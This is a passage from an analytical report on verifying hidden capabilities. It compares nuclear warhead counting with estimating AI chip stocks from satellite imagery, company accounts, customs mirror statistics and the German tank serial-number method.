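| Total | | 4,400 | 1,796 | 2,604 |

Another 1,020 or so retired warheads await dismantlement.

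Images are most useful for testing what officials claim. In December 2025 the commander of Russia's missile forces announced that crews had loaded the last new Yars missile into its silo in the Kaluga region, but satellite images from March 2026 showed two silos at that field where work had not yet begun. Images could easily miss a change in the number of warheads on each missile. Russia could load its existing bombers to capacity within hours or days, its submarines within months and its land-based missiles within years. With New START's data exchanges gone, the researchers expect their confidence to fall each year.

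### Launchers that carry either kind of warhead

The method does not work for dual-capable launchers, which can fire nuclear or conventional weapons. Nearly all of Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons use them, and Russia has fired several types of dual-capable missile at Ukraine with conventional warheads. Assigning a nuclear warhead to every such launcher would greatly overestimate the arsenal, so the table's figure of 1,794 does not come from multiplying launchers by warheads. Kristensen and colleagues have little confidence in the figure, and revised it after the US military published its own total for Russia.

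China's DF-26, a missile with a range of about 4,000 kilometres, shows how much counting launchers or missiles can overstate the number of nuclear warheads. The Pentagon counts 300 launchers and 550 missiles, but Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* that China has assigned only about 100 warheads to the whole force. According to some analysts, crews can swap a conventional warhead for a nuclear one even after the missile is on its truck. If so, even a perfect photograph of the truck would not show whether the missile is nuclear-armed. Knowing which unit owns the truck would not be enough either, since at least one brigade reportedly trains for both conventional and nuclear missions.

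### China's silo fields

In 2021 several non-governmental groups, including the Federation of American Scientists, revealed that China was building three fields of missile silos in its northern deserts. Yumen has 120 silos, Hami 110 and Yulin 90. The silos are about three kilometres apart, and each field covers roughly 800 to 1,100 square kilometres. Nobody seriously disputes the total of 320 silos, but it is only a rough guide to how many missiles or warheads China has.

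The Pentagon reported in 2025 that China had probably loaded more than 100 of the silos. Kristensen and colleagues searched images from several commercial companies and found no widespread loading. This does not refute the Pentagon's report, because the Pentagon has better sensors and may have seen work that took place between commercial images. In spring 2024 the researchers saw covers over more than 30 silos at Yumen, but these were too low for crews to load a missile underneath. The covers probably protected repairs to silo lids, which US intelligence had reported earlier that year were faulty.

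China's whole force of intercontinental missiles has a similar gap between launchers and missiles. The Pentagon estimates that China has 550 launchers but only 400 missiles, so at least 150 launchers must be empty. Kristensen and colleagues count 475 launchers and think that just over 300 may have missiles.

Warheads are even harder to count. If each of the 320 new silos held a missile with one warhead, they would hold 320 warheads in total, or 960 if each held a larger missile that carries three. If China keeps the warheads elsewhere in peacetime, as it has traditionally done, the silos could contain none. In notes to the Notebook's table of Chinese forces, Kristensen (2026) estimates, with considerable uncertainty, that only about 34 Chinese warheads were on missiles of any kind in January 2026.

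The Notebook estimates China's whole stockpile at 620 warheads, close to the Pentagon's "low 600s". This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the Notebook's estimate partly depends on the Pentagon's. Kristensen and colleagues can't reproduce the Pentagon's number from the forces they observe unless they assign up to 160 warheads to the new silos, and without those their total would be about 460. The Pentagon's estimate is therefore a reason to think the extra warheads exist, while the silos are only a plausible explanation of what they are for. China's estimated stocks of fissile material provide a looser check, since they could support about 1,000 warheads.

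### What a data centre looks like from above

A data centre has no equivalent of a missile hatch that analysts can count from above, but most of its supporting equipment is outdoors. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* sets out what an analyst can recognise and at what resolution, meaning the width of ground that one pixel covers.

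| Feature | Appearance from above | Resolution needed | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land clearing and large new buildings | Bare ground, then outlines and roofs | 10 metres, available free | Any large building site looks similar |
| Data hall | Very large building with a flat, pale roof | 50 cm | Warehouses, though these have loading bays for trucks |
| Substation | Grey lot with transformers and steel frames | 50 cm | It may be indoors, or serve a neighbour |
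| Gas turbines | Large units in rows with round exhaust stacks | 50 cm | The power plant may be elsewhere |
| Backup generators | Thin rectangles in rows, without fans | 50 cm | They may not cover the site's full load |
| Cooling towers | Blocks with a few large fans | 50 cm | Confusion with other cooling equipment |
| Air-cooled chillers | Boxes with a grid of small fans | Finer than 30 cm | Water-cooled chillers are usually indoors |

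No single feature is conclusive, so analysts look for the combination. They also rarely start without some idea of the location. For example, Epoch AI learned from press reports that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi. Its researchers then searched images of the county for freshly cleared land and recognised the buildings because they matched an Amazon site in Indiana.

### From fans to chips

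Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its researchers estimate computing capacity from such images. They start with cooling because nearly all the electricity that chips use becomes heat, and the equipment that removes it has to be large. An Epoch researcher told 404 Media, for *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, that cooling is a useful clue because there is often little direct information about a site's power.

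The researchers identify the type of cooling unit, count its fans and measure its size. They compare these with the specifications of hundreds of commercial products to estimate how much heat each unit can remove. Two formulas then give the site's power:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

facility power = IT power × peak overhead

IT power is what the servers and network equipment can draw. Facility power adds cooling, lighting and electrical losses. Epoch AI normally assumes that peak facility power is 1.2 times IT power for the big cloud companies and 1.4 times for everyone else. The cooling overhead accounts for the heat that cooling equipment removes from other equipment, such as power supplies.

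One building at Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, provides a good test. It has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and the model gives them a total capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit lists their water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute. By the industry's usual conversion, every 3 gallons a minute removes 4,396 watts of heat:

144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 watts = about 212 megawatts

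That is a difference of less than 1%. In other cases, where Epoch had a less direct figure for comparison, the model's estimates ranged from 77% to 118% of that figure. But Epoch had tuned the model on the same data, so the error at a new site could easily be larger. Epoch estimates more broadly that the true IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the model's estimate four times out of five. If the model estimated 100 megawatts, the true figure would usually be between 71 and 140.

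Misidentifying the type of equipment can cause much larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the researchers first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. They corrected the error, but they might have missed it if the figure had been more plausible.

To get from power to chips, they divide:

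number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

The last two factors cover the rest of the server and the other IT equipment. Photographs don't show the type of chip, so Epoch AI usually infers it from what the owner was buying at the time, and assumes that chips start running about three months after they are sold. For a Google site that opened in early 2026, it assumes a mix of Google's two latest TPUs. Errors in the sales estimates can therefore carry over into the estimate for a building.

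### One building, several answers

Suppose a large cloud company has a site with 100 megawatts of facility power, full of H100s. At an overhead of 1.2, about 83 megawatts are available for IT equipment. Nvidia's specification for its eight-chip H100 server gives a maximum of 10.2 kilowatts, or nearly 1.3 per chip. Epoch's allowance for other IT equipment adds 14%, which makes 1.45 kilowatts. Using 1.4 as a round figure:

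100,000 kilowatts ÷ 1.2 ÷ 1.4 kilowatts = about 60,000 chips

The answer is 57,000 with 1.45 kilowatts, and 55,000 with an overhead of 1.3, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives as typical.

Colossus, xAI's data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, allows a rough check. According to the Federation of American Scientists, it has 200,000 chips and a published capacity of 300 megawatts. If every chip drew as much power as an H100, the same calculation would give 179,000 chips. With an overhead of 1.4, Epoch's default for a company such as xAI, it would give 153,000, almost a quarter below the reported number.

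Suppose the 100-megawatt site used the newer B200 instead. Nvidia rates this chip at up to 1.2 kilowatts in its 72-chip racks, and Epoch's allowances for everything else in such a system multiply that by 1.74. Each chip then needs about 2.1 kilowatts, so the site holds about 40,000. That is a third fewer chips than before, but they provide about 90,000 H100e of capacity, which is 50% more.

Finally, if the owner has completed the building and its cooling but installed only half the racks, the site holds 30,000 H100s or 20,000 B200s, but the roof has the same fans. One photograph is therefore consistent with anything from 30,000 to 90,000 H100e, before allowing for error in the power estimate.

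Epoch AI's figures for real sites show how much the choice of chip matters. The table combines its late-2026 figures for the largest sites with figures from its *Google Omaha* and *Huawei Horinger*.

| Site | Main chips | IT power (megawatts) | H100e | H100e per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Nvidia | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | Nvidia | 946 | 1,112,000 | 1,180 |
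| Omaha, Nebraska | Google | 237 | 199,000 | 840 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 | 790 |
| Horinger, Inner Mongolia | Huawei | 170 | 81,000 | 480 |

Horinger has 18% of Colossus 2's power but only 7% of its computing capacity. An analyst who compared the two sites by power alone would overrate the Chinese one by a factor of about 2.5. The capacity figures mostly depend on Epoch's assumptions about which chips are inside, so the table illustrates why chip type matters but does not test those assumptions.

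### Can images show computing power at all?

In late 2024 the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power, because the number, type and power consumption of chips are hard to determine from the images. The Federation of American Scientists study responds that images can still verify construction and visible equipment independently of the owner and support broad estimates of capacity, though they cannot show the chips themselves.

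Epoch's later results suggest that Heim and Pilz were too pessimistic about power capacity, at least for large sites with visible cooling. They remain right about actual consumption and about chip type, which Epoch has to get from other evidence. The study adds that images taken before the roof goes on can show the foundations, and the layout may indicate how many rows of racks the owner plans, though not whether the racks were later filled.

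The study examines two sites. The first is a data centre that the company Khazna is building in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with 20 halls of 5 megawatts each. The analyst compared images from May 2024 to November 2025 with Khazna's announcements. Khazna announced on 15 October 2024 that it had broken ground, and an image from the day before supported this. On 21 April 2025 it announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 3 April showed unfinished foundations, and what looked like the steel frame was only nearing completion in August. The study acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". Khazna first promised operation by the third quarter of 2025, then moved completion of the initial phase to December 2026.

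At Colossus, the analyst identified equipment at a working site. The local utility had published the capacity of two substations, 8 and 150 megawatts. A third looked about as large as the 150-megawatt one, so the analyst inferred that it had the same capacity, which matched the utility's announcement of a further 150 megawatts. The inference was sensible, but it depended on the utility having already published a figure for a substation of similar size.

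The gas turbines at Colossus needed no such conversion, because a photograph can come close to proving a violation when a rule limits something large and outdoors. In 2024 xAI was offered permits for 15 temporary turbines, but photographs from a chartered aircraft in April 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, the company began removing the excess. A satellite image from October showed 12, within the 15 it was then permitted to run.

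The estimate of the site's total power was less precise. Epoch's cooling calculations gave about 200 to 500 megawatts, which includes the published figure of 300 but corresponds to anywhere from 120,000 to 300,000 H100s by the calculation above. The study also covered only two sites, both already known and well documented, and the analyst had worked on Epoch's image annotations. It therefore gives little indication of how well the method would work in a country that publishes no permits or utility data. According to the study, images are poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch.

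### Heat, permits and electricity

Ordinary images show equipment whether or not it is running. Thermal cameras can show which parts are warm, so they might help with the half-filled building. SatVu, a British company that sells thermal satellite images, released an image of a large American data centre that it says shows which chillers, transformers and electrical yards are active. Its HotSat-2 satellite, launched in March 2026, has a resolution of up to 3.5 metres, enough to distinguish buildings and large equipment but not individual fans. Epoch sometimes uses thermal video from drones for the same purpose.

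Heat doesn't show what the computers are being used for, however. The space-industry publication Payload reported on a similar SatVu image of a cryptocurrency mine in Rockdale, Texas, which also turns a great deal of electricity into heat. Cold equipment is ambiguous too, since the hall behind it may be empty or full of chips that are idle that day.

Electricity data have the same problem. According to Epoch AI, data centres typically draw 60% to 80% of their capacity on average. If a utility reports that a site uses 50 megawatts on average, the site could hold about 37,000 H100s running at 80% of capacity, about 50,000 at 60%, or 30,000 running at full capacity all the time. The meter reading narrows the estimate, but a more precise count requires knowing how heavily the owner uses the chips.

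Permits are often more informative than images, particularly about a site's future. Backup generators burn diesel, so American data centres normally need air-quality permits, which list the number of generators and the capacity of each. Permit applications may also include blueprints and the number of buildings planned. But plans change, and the largest AI sites increasingly install less backup power than they use. Epoch therefore compares sources where it can. For Stargate Abilene, estimates of facility power from six sources ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch settled on 147.

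Many of these documents are available only because a government requires them and lets the public read them. What is published varies between American local governments and much more between countries. A government that wanted to keep its computing capacity secret could stop publishing them, as nuclear-armed states have done with their warhead figures. Satellites would still show the buildings, but analysts would lose much of the evidence they use to interpret them.

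### Sites too small or too ordinary to notice

By 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's working AI computing capacity, up from 44% in September, as given in its *AI data centers*. The 90% range runs from 30% to 79%, partly because the world total is itself an estimate. Most of the missing capacity is probably not secret. The database concentrates on the United States and on large sites that opened in 2024 or later, and Epoch AI warns that the many sites below 100 megawatts could together hold a significant amount.

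The Federation of American Scientists study likewise covers only sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts. Smaller sites may occupy part of an office block or an existing industrial building, with nothing distinctive outside. Twenty 5-megawatt sites could together hold the same 60,000 H100s as the single site in the example, and an analyst might not recognise any of the sites.

Even a large site may not stand out in satellite images. Amazon's standard data centre can hold tens of thousands of its Trainium chips but has no obvious cooling fans outside, and Epoch AI's cooling model does not cover this design. Epoch's researchers expect such buildings to become less practical as chips use more power in less space. The record for IT power at a single site has also doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch. Satellites are therefore becoming a better way to watch the biggest clusters,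 but not older and smaller sites, or those whose owners deliberately hide them.

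## Tracing shipments and company accounts

Neither production totals nor satellite images reliably show who owns what. To divide a known total among its holders, analysts turn to paperwork, mainly the accounts that companies publish and the records that customs services keep. Every item has an owner, so the parts must add up:

total = holder A + holder B + … + everyone else

Analysts usually calculate the last term by subtracting known holders' amounts from the total, so errors in the other terms carry over into it.

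### Registers of the arms trade

The United Nations set up its Register of Conventional Arms in 1991. Each year it asks member states how many tanks, combat aircraft, warships and other major weapons they exported and imported, so every transfer should appear twice. If an exporter reports 30 armoured vehicles and the importer reports 20, the other ten may have arrived the following January, the two governments may classify them differently, or one report may be wrong.

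Most transfers have no second report to compare. The Arms Control Association's *The Case for Strengthening Transparency in Conventional Arms Transfers* counts 41 submissions in the Register's online database at the end of September 2022, out of 193 UN members. If every state were equally likely to report, both sides would have reported only about 4.5% of transfers, and neither side would have reported 62%. The true figures are probably better, because several large exporters report regularly.

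Much of the decline comes from states that have stopped filing "nil returns", statements that they had traded nothing. Without these returns, a state that bought nothing looks the same as one that bought 100 tanks and did not report them. Reports may also leave out weapons that a state buys from its own factories. Mensah and Holtom (2022) explain that reporting these purchases remains optional, so a country with a large arms industry can appear to have acquired very little.

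The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) uses open sources to compile a database of major weapons transfers going back to 1950. According to SIPRI's *Sources and methods*, a deal enters the database only when researchers have reliable information that the buyer has placed an order or that deliveries have begun. A transfer can therefore appear even if neither government has reported it. The drawback is that recent figures are provisional, and SIPRI revises figures for every year in the database as evidence arrives.

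It also compares five-year periods, because a few large deliveries can distort a single year. The Moscow Times (2026) reported that, by this measure, Russia's share of world arms exports fell from 21% in 2016–20 to 6.8% in 2021–25. The timing of a few shipments is very unlikely to explain a fall that large.

SIPRI measures the volume of weapons in a unit of its own. Adding up prices would not work as well, because governments have no agreed definition of "arms" and no standard way of collecting the figures. The World Peace Foundation found that two US government series put some European countries' arms exports well below those countries' own figures. The compilers did not disclose their sources, so nobody could tell whether the lower figures were justified.

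### From a world total to owners

AI chips have no equivalent of the UN Register. Epoch AI instead starts from its estimate of world sales, about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, and assigns the chips to owners. Some are easy to assign, because Google owned all of its TPUs until the end of 2025, and Amazon all of its Trainium chips. Nvidia's are harder, because it has many customers and sells largely through server manufacturers.

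Nvidia tells investors roughly what share of its data-centre revenue comes from its largest customers. For most of 2025, it put the share from "large cloud service providers" at about half, which Epoch AI takes to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. For the quarter ending in January 2026, it put the share from "hyperscalers" at slightly over half, but this group also includes Meta. Including Meta would have brought the earlier figure closer to 60%, so these companies' combined share fell even though the two reported percentages are almost identical.

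The researchers divide the group's share among its members using estimates by financial analysts, who attributed about 9.5% of Nvidia's total revenue in 2024 to Meta. Data-centre products brought in about 88% of the total, so Meta's share of data-centre revenue was about 11% (9.5 ÷ 0.88).

The researchers then check the result against the companies' capital spending. If Meta's share had stayed at 11% in 2025, Nvidia products would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's investment just as Meta was spending heavily on AI. They find this implausible and raise the share to about 13%. Their other estimates for 2025 are 21% for Microsoft, about 9% each for Amazon and Google, and 7–8% for Oracle.

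A share of revenue is not quite a share of chips, because the biggest customers get a discount. If they account for a fraction h of the market and pay a fraction d less than everyone else, each dollar buys them more chips than average by this factor:

(1 − h × d) ÷ (1 − d)

With h at 50% and d between 5% and 10%, the factor is 1.03 to 1.06. If Nvidia sold a million chips, a customer that accounted for 21% of its revenue would have received about 216,000 to 222,000 of them.

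CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia chips, publishes more about its own fleet. In 2024 it added 197,000 chips and 290 megawatts of capacity, or 1,472 watts per chip. For 2025 it disclosed only the added power, 490 megawatts, which Epoch AI converts into about 247,000 newer chips. As a check, the whole fleet should have earned about $4.9 billion in rent that year, close to CoreWeave's reported revenue of $5.1 billion.

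| Holder | Estimated capacity at the end of 2025 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Google | About 5 million H100e, including almost 4 million in TPUs (range 3.1 to 4.5 million) | Supplier's revenue; share of Nvidia's sales |
| Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle together | About 9 million | Shares of Nvidia's sales; capital spending; Amazon's own chips |
| Chinese companies, without smuggled chips | Just over 1 million | Sales of chips designed for China; estimates of Huawei's output |
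| CoreWeave | 852,000 (range 811,000 to 866,000) | Company filings |
| xAI | About 550,000 | Capacity of its two Memphis sites |
| Everyone else | Roughly 3 million | Remainder |

The Google and Chinese figures come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The five hyperscalers own about 71% of the total, so the figures for the four companies together and for everyone else follow by subtraction.

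The ranges run from the 5th to the 95th percentile of a simulation. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* warns against assuming that when two companies' ranges overlap, either could have more. If Nvidia sold between 10 and 14 million H100e, of which company A bought 20–22% and company B 17–19%, then A has 2.0 to 3.1 million and B has 1.7 to 2.7 million. The ranges overlap, but A has more in every case, because an error in the total moves both figures together and A's share is always larger.

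An estimate with a narrow range can still contain an arithmetic error. Epoch AI's figure for CoreWeave includes chips still waiting for a power supply. Epoch AI adds 79,000 of these to about 497,000 in service, which makes 576,000, but gives the total as 520,000. One of these numbers is presumably wrong. The published range spans only about 6% of the estimate, too little to cover the difference.

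A larger error came to light on 15 April 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026), the researchers had listed Oracle's Nvidia chips under Oracle without subtracting them from "Other". The double count inflated the world total by around 1 million H100e, or about 5%. Oracle's chip count was unaffected, but the percentage for "Other" was too high and every named holder's was too low. For example, the 14.2 million H100e owned by five companies are 71% of a total of 20 million but 68% of 21 million. This may be why Epoch AI's newsletter put their share at "about two-thirds", while its website now gives 71%. Comparing the owners' total with the separate estimate of chip sales would catch such an error, because the two should match.

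A government worried about diversion would most want detail about the remainder, which includes dozens of smaller cloud companies, because most smuggled chips appear to have passed through server assemblers or small Asian cloud companies. The method works best for large American companies, which few people suspect of diverting chips.

### Mirror statistics and the Malaysian gap

Customs records show chip shipments by country instead of by company. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* combines these records with data on domestic production and reports that 72% of the AI computing capacity added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. The Chinese figure is not comparable with the 5% in the ownership data, which covers a shorter period, leaves out smuggled chips and classifies chips by the owner's nationality.

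Each shipment between two countries should appear in the records of both. Mirror statistics compare one country's recorded exports with the other's recorded imports. The UN Register allows a similar comparison for weapons. For 2024–25, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI describes the $3.2 billion gap as consistent with smuggling on that scale.

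The direction of the gap is consistent with smuggling. An exporter evading US and Malaysian controls has a reason to misdescribe the goods when they leave Malaysia, but the importer may have no reason to do so when they arrive in China. However, several innocent causes could produce the same pattern.

| Explanation | How it would create a gap | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Re-exports | Malaysia records a server's export to Hong Kong; China later records an import of Malaysian origin | Add Malaysia's exports to Hong Kong and Singapore, then check how many Malaysian servers those ports sent on to China |
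| Customs codes | Malaysia records a shipment as computer parts and China records it as servers | Compare the two categories added together |
| Valuation | China includes freight and insurance in the price and Malaysia does not, or the exporter declares a lower price | Compare numbers of servers, or their weight, instead of dollars |
| Timing | Goods leave in December and arrive in January | Shift one country's figures by a month or two |

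Freight and insurance can explain very little of the gap. Even if they added 10%, Malaysia's $0.6 billion would become $0.66 billion, leaving more than $3.1 billion unexplained. Differences in timing should also matter little over two full years, unless trade surged at the end.

Nvidia classifies its AI servers under customs code 8471.50 and its accelerator boards under 8473.30 (TrendForce, 2025), and a careless exporter could easily confuse the two. The broader heading 8471 covers everything from laptops to AI servers, according to Tom's Hardware. Prices help distinguish them, because machines worth hundreds of thousands of dollars each cannot be laptops.

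Re-exports are the explanation most likely to account for a mismatch of billions of dollars, because customs services normally record imports by country of origin and exports by last known destination. Even if the servers did pass through Hong Kong, they might still contain restricted chips, and every customs form could still be accurate. Some of the $3.8 billion may also be ordinary servers that anyone is allowed to sell to China.

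Malaysian seizures support the smuggling explanation, but only for small amounts. In October 2026, customs officers at Kuala Lumpur's main airport found 30 AI servers worth $12.2 million, declared as electrical components (Associated Press, *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls*, 2026). In June they had found 72 servers worth about $13 million, labeled as computer parts (The Next Web, *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export*, 2026). False labels like these would produce the gap in the statistics. But the two shipments together equal less than 1% of that gap, and both came after the period it covers.

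Even if smuggling accounted for the whole gap, the number of chips would be uncertain. The servers seized in October were worth about $407,000 each on average. At that price, $3.2 billion would buy nearly 7,900 servers, or about 63,000 chips if each server holds eight. One reported grey-market price in China for a server with eight of Nvidia's newer B300 chips is $1 million, at which the same sum would buy fewer than 26,000 chips.

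Serial numbers can trace individual shipments, which trade totals cannot. After a rack of 72 restricted Nvidia chips turned up in a Shanghai data centre, its manufacturer, Gigabyte of Taiwan, matched the serial numbers to a delivery to a Malaysian customer in late 2025. Gigabyte says it had the necessary permits and a signed promise not to resell to restricted destinations, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026). If manufacturers checked serial numbers for a random sample of servers in China, analysts could estimate how many had come through Malaysia. The main difficulty would be getting access to the servers.

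### Tenders and shipment records

Records of individual purchases are much less complete than national statistics, but they can identify the people involved. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese government records and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips cost $1.7 million, about $30,000 each. The buyers included them in much larger contracts with little-known suppliers, so a search of contract titles alone might have missed them.

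In trade data for 2023 to 2025, the investigators also found 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India or Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* adds that some entries lacked freight or insurance values, or gave suspiciously round prices. One Hong Kong importer handled $8.7 million of chips on one day in March 2025. That equals about two-thirds of the value of all 50 shipments, so the total depends heavily on whether the investigators found a few large entries.

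C4ADS says its counts almost certainly understate the trade, because it covered only six months of government records and only documents that named the chips. That inference is reasonable, but there is no basis for scaling the counts up, because nobody knows what fraction of such sales leaves a public record.

The report's largest figure, $4.6 billion, is the value of Nvidia hardware that Megaspeed, a Singapore company, imported from 2022 to 2025. The report says the company's ultimate owners may have ties to China. Tom's Hardware presents the whole sum as chips that reached China, but import records show only that the hardware entered South-East Asia. The uncertainty about Megaspeed's owners is a reason to investigate where the hardware went next.

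Shipment records often omit details needed to identify the goods. The research firm WireScreen studied a Chinese reseller that advertised 80 servers with restricted Nvidia chips, supposedly in Malaysia and available for delivery to Russia. Trade data showed that the reseller had sent servers and semiconductors to Russian companies. But the records did not identify the maker of the processors, so WireScreen could not confirm that any shipment contained restricted chips, according to TechRadar's *A Chinese reseller is pitching Nvidia B300 servers stored in Malaysia*.

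### What US licences show about legal sales

On 19 November 2026 the chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee used a power under the export control law to release normally confidential licensing figures for China. They show that the Commerce Department approved 879,000 advanced chips between December 2025 and May 2026, out of 3.4 million that companies had asked to ship. The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* lists 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, together 31% of the approvals.

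The chips were Nvidia's H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X. The H200 matches the H100 in peak arithmetic and has more memory. If the companies had delivered all of the chips, the shipments would have added nearly as much capacity as Chinese companies officially owned at the end of 2025.

Hardly any of the approved H200 chips were delivered. Reuters reported in May that about ten companies had permission to buy them but had received none. In July a Commerce Department official told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping the chips.

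Licences had overstated sales before. In 2021 Congress released data on licences worth $61 billion for suppliers to Huawei. The Commerce Department responded that exporters use only about half of all licences, according to Up News Info's *Huawei, SMIC suppliers received billions worth of licenses for U.S. goods*. Licences generally last four years, so some sales may come long after approval. An analyst can therefore treat approvals as a ceiling on legal sales of these chips, but needs delivery records to estimate China's stock.

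### Buyers and users

Even a perfect delivery record identifies only the buyer of a chip, who may not be its user. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their computing power and rent most of it from cloud companies. Epoch AI assigns rented chips to the cloud company, but in September 2026 it began publishing separate estimates of use for five leading developers (Epoch AI, *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026).

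Renting also lets a company use chips in another country without importing them. Head Topics' *Nvidia AI Chips Still Reach China Despite US Export Controls* cites a fund manager's example of a customer in Shenzhen logging in to Nvidia chips that sit lawfully in the Malaysian state of Johor. In March 2025 Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives of data, planning to build AI models in data centres there and bring the models home, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Fortune (2025) summarised. The chips used to build those models would not have appeared in China's import records.

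If a Singapore cloud company put 100,000 H100-equivalents in Johor, Malaysia, and rented them all to a Chinese developer, ownership data would count the chips under Singapore, import data under Malaysia and usage data under China. All three would be correct. An analyst would need the cloud company's customer records to learn who was using the chips, because its published accounts and customs declarations don't contain that information.

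## Estimating what went unobserved

Accounts and customs forms cover only what someone recorded. A state at war does not publish its tank production, and smugglers do not publish their sales, so analysts have to estimate totals from the few items they observe. They can use the serial numbers on those items, the overlap between separate lists of cases, or an assumption about what share of cases is detected.

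### The serial-number formula

Suppose a factory numbers its tanks 1, 2, 3 and so on, and an enemy captures four of them, numbered 19, 40, 42 and 60. The factory made at least 60 tanks. It probably made more, because four captured tanks are unlikely to include the last one made.

*The German Tank Problem & Navigating by Scent* (2026) explains the usual estimate through the gaps between the numbers. The captors have not seen 56 of the numbers below 60. These fall into four gaps, of 18, 20, 1 and 17 numbers, which makes 14 on average. If the gap above the highest number is about as long as the average gap below it, the factory made 60 + 14 = 74 tanks. With k tanks seen and m as the highest number, the average gap is (m − k) ÷ k, so the estimate is:

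N = m + (m − k) ÷ k = m + m/k − 1

Clark, Gonye and Miller (2021), in *Lessons from the German Tank Problem*, derive the same formula from probabilities. If every set of k tanks is equally likely to fall into enemy hands, the highest number in the sample will on average be:

k × (N + 1) ÷ (k + 1)

For 74 tanks and a sample of four, the average is 4 × 75 ÷ 5 = 60. Substituting the observed m for this average and solving for N gives the formula above.

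A sample of four tanks gives an imprecise estimate. If the factory had made 125, there would still be about a 5% chance that four random tanks would all have numbers of 60 or less, so the data fit any total from 60 to about 125. With 20 tanks and the same highest number, the estimate would be 62 and the corresponding upper limit about 68.

The formula needs numbers that run in sequence and a sample in which every tank has the same chance of appearing. It also assumes that the series starts at 1. Clark and colleagues deal with an unknown starting number by using the spread s between the lowest and highest numbers seen:

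N = s × (1 + 2 ÷ (k − 1)) − 1

In the example the spread is 41, which gives about 67 tanks.

### German tanks, and the estimates that failed

In early 1943 analysts at the US embassy in London began collecting markings from captured German equipment, starting with tyres. Ruggles and Brodie (1947), in *An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II*, compared the resulting estimates with the records of the German armaments ministry. For monthly tank production they found:

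| Month | Tanks actually built | Estimate from serial numbers | Estimate from conventional intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1940 | 122 | 169 | 1,000 |
| June 1941 | 271 | 244 | 1,550 |
| August 1942 | 342 | 327 | 1,550 |

The serial-number estimates were 39% too high in the first month, then 10% and 4% too low. The conventional estimates, based on agents' reports, prisoners' statements and guesses about German industry, were 4.5 to 8 times the true figures.

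The formula was hard to apply to chassis numbers because German authorities gave each tank manufacturer bands of numbers, and manufacturers did not always use a whole band. The analysts noticed that few of the numbers they collected fell near the top of any block of 100. For one type of tank, 42% were in the lowest quarter of a block and only 10% in the highest. From this pattern, the analysts could estimate how many numbers the manufacturers had skipped. Gearbox numbers were easier to use because they ran without breaks.

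Shortly before the Normandy landings, the analysts estimated production of the new Panther tank from the wheels of just two vehicles. Each Panther had 48 rubber-tyred wheels, and each tyre carried the number of its mould. For one tyre maker, they had about 20 tyres with a highest mould number of 77, which gives an estimate of 77 + 77/20 − 1, or about 80 moulds. They combined such counts with British manufacturers' figures for how many tyres a mould could produce, and estimated that Germany made 270 Panthers in February 1944. German records show 276. The accuracy must have been partly luck, since the analysts also had to guess how many wheels went for spares and assume that the moulds were in full use.

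The estimates failed when these conditions did not hold. The analysts underestimated assault gun production by 71% in 1942 and 62% in 1943, because the field teams neglected assault guns in favor of recording tanks. In their first report on the V-2 rocket, the analysts counted at least 670 when Germany had built 1,900. Most of the missing rockets were experimental ones, which had their own number series and never landed in England or Belgium.

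Their estimate for the V-1 flying bomb was wrong for a different reason. They counted components and concluded that Germany had built 18,000 bombs in June and July 1944. The true figure was probably no more than 6,000, because a shortage of sheet metal held up final assembly while factories kept making components. An analyst who estimated AI chip production by counting memory stacks during a shortage of packaging capacity would make the same mistake.

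### Russian drones and missiles

Ukraine now collects similar evidence from wreckage. In October 2023, a fragment of a Russian-made Shahed attack drone carried the number Ы421, from which Long War Journal's *Drone Fragment Offers Clue About Russia’s Shahed-136 Production Rate* (2023) inferred that Russia had built at least 400. Polonska's *Shahed production in Russia hits 2,000 drones monthly* (2024) reported that a drone used against Kharkiv on 21 December 2024 had the number Ы11934. Polonska's *Ukraine downs 30,000th Shahed* (2025) reported that Ukraine had shot down a drone numbered Ы30000 by mid-July 2025.

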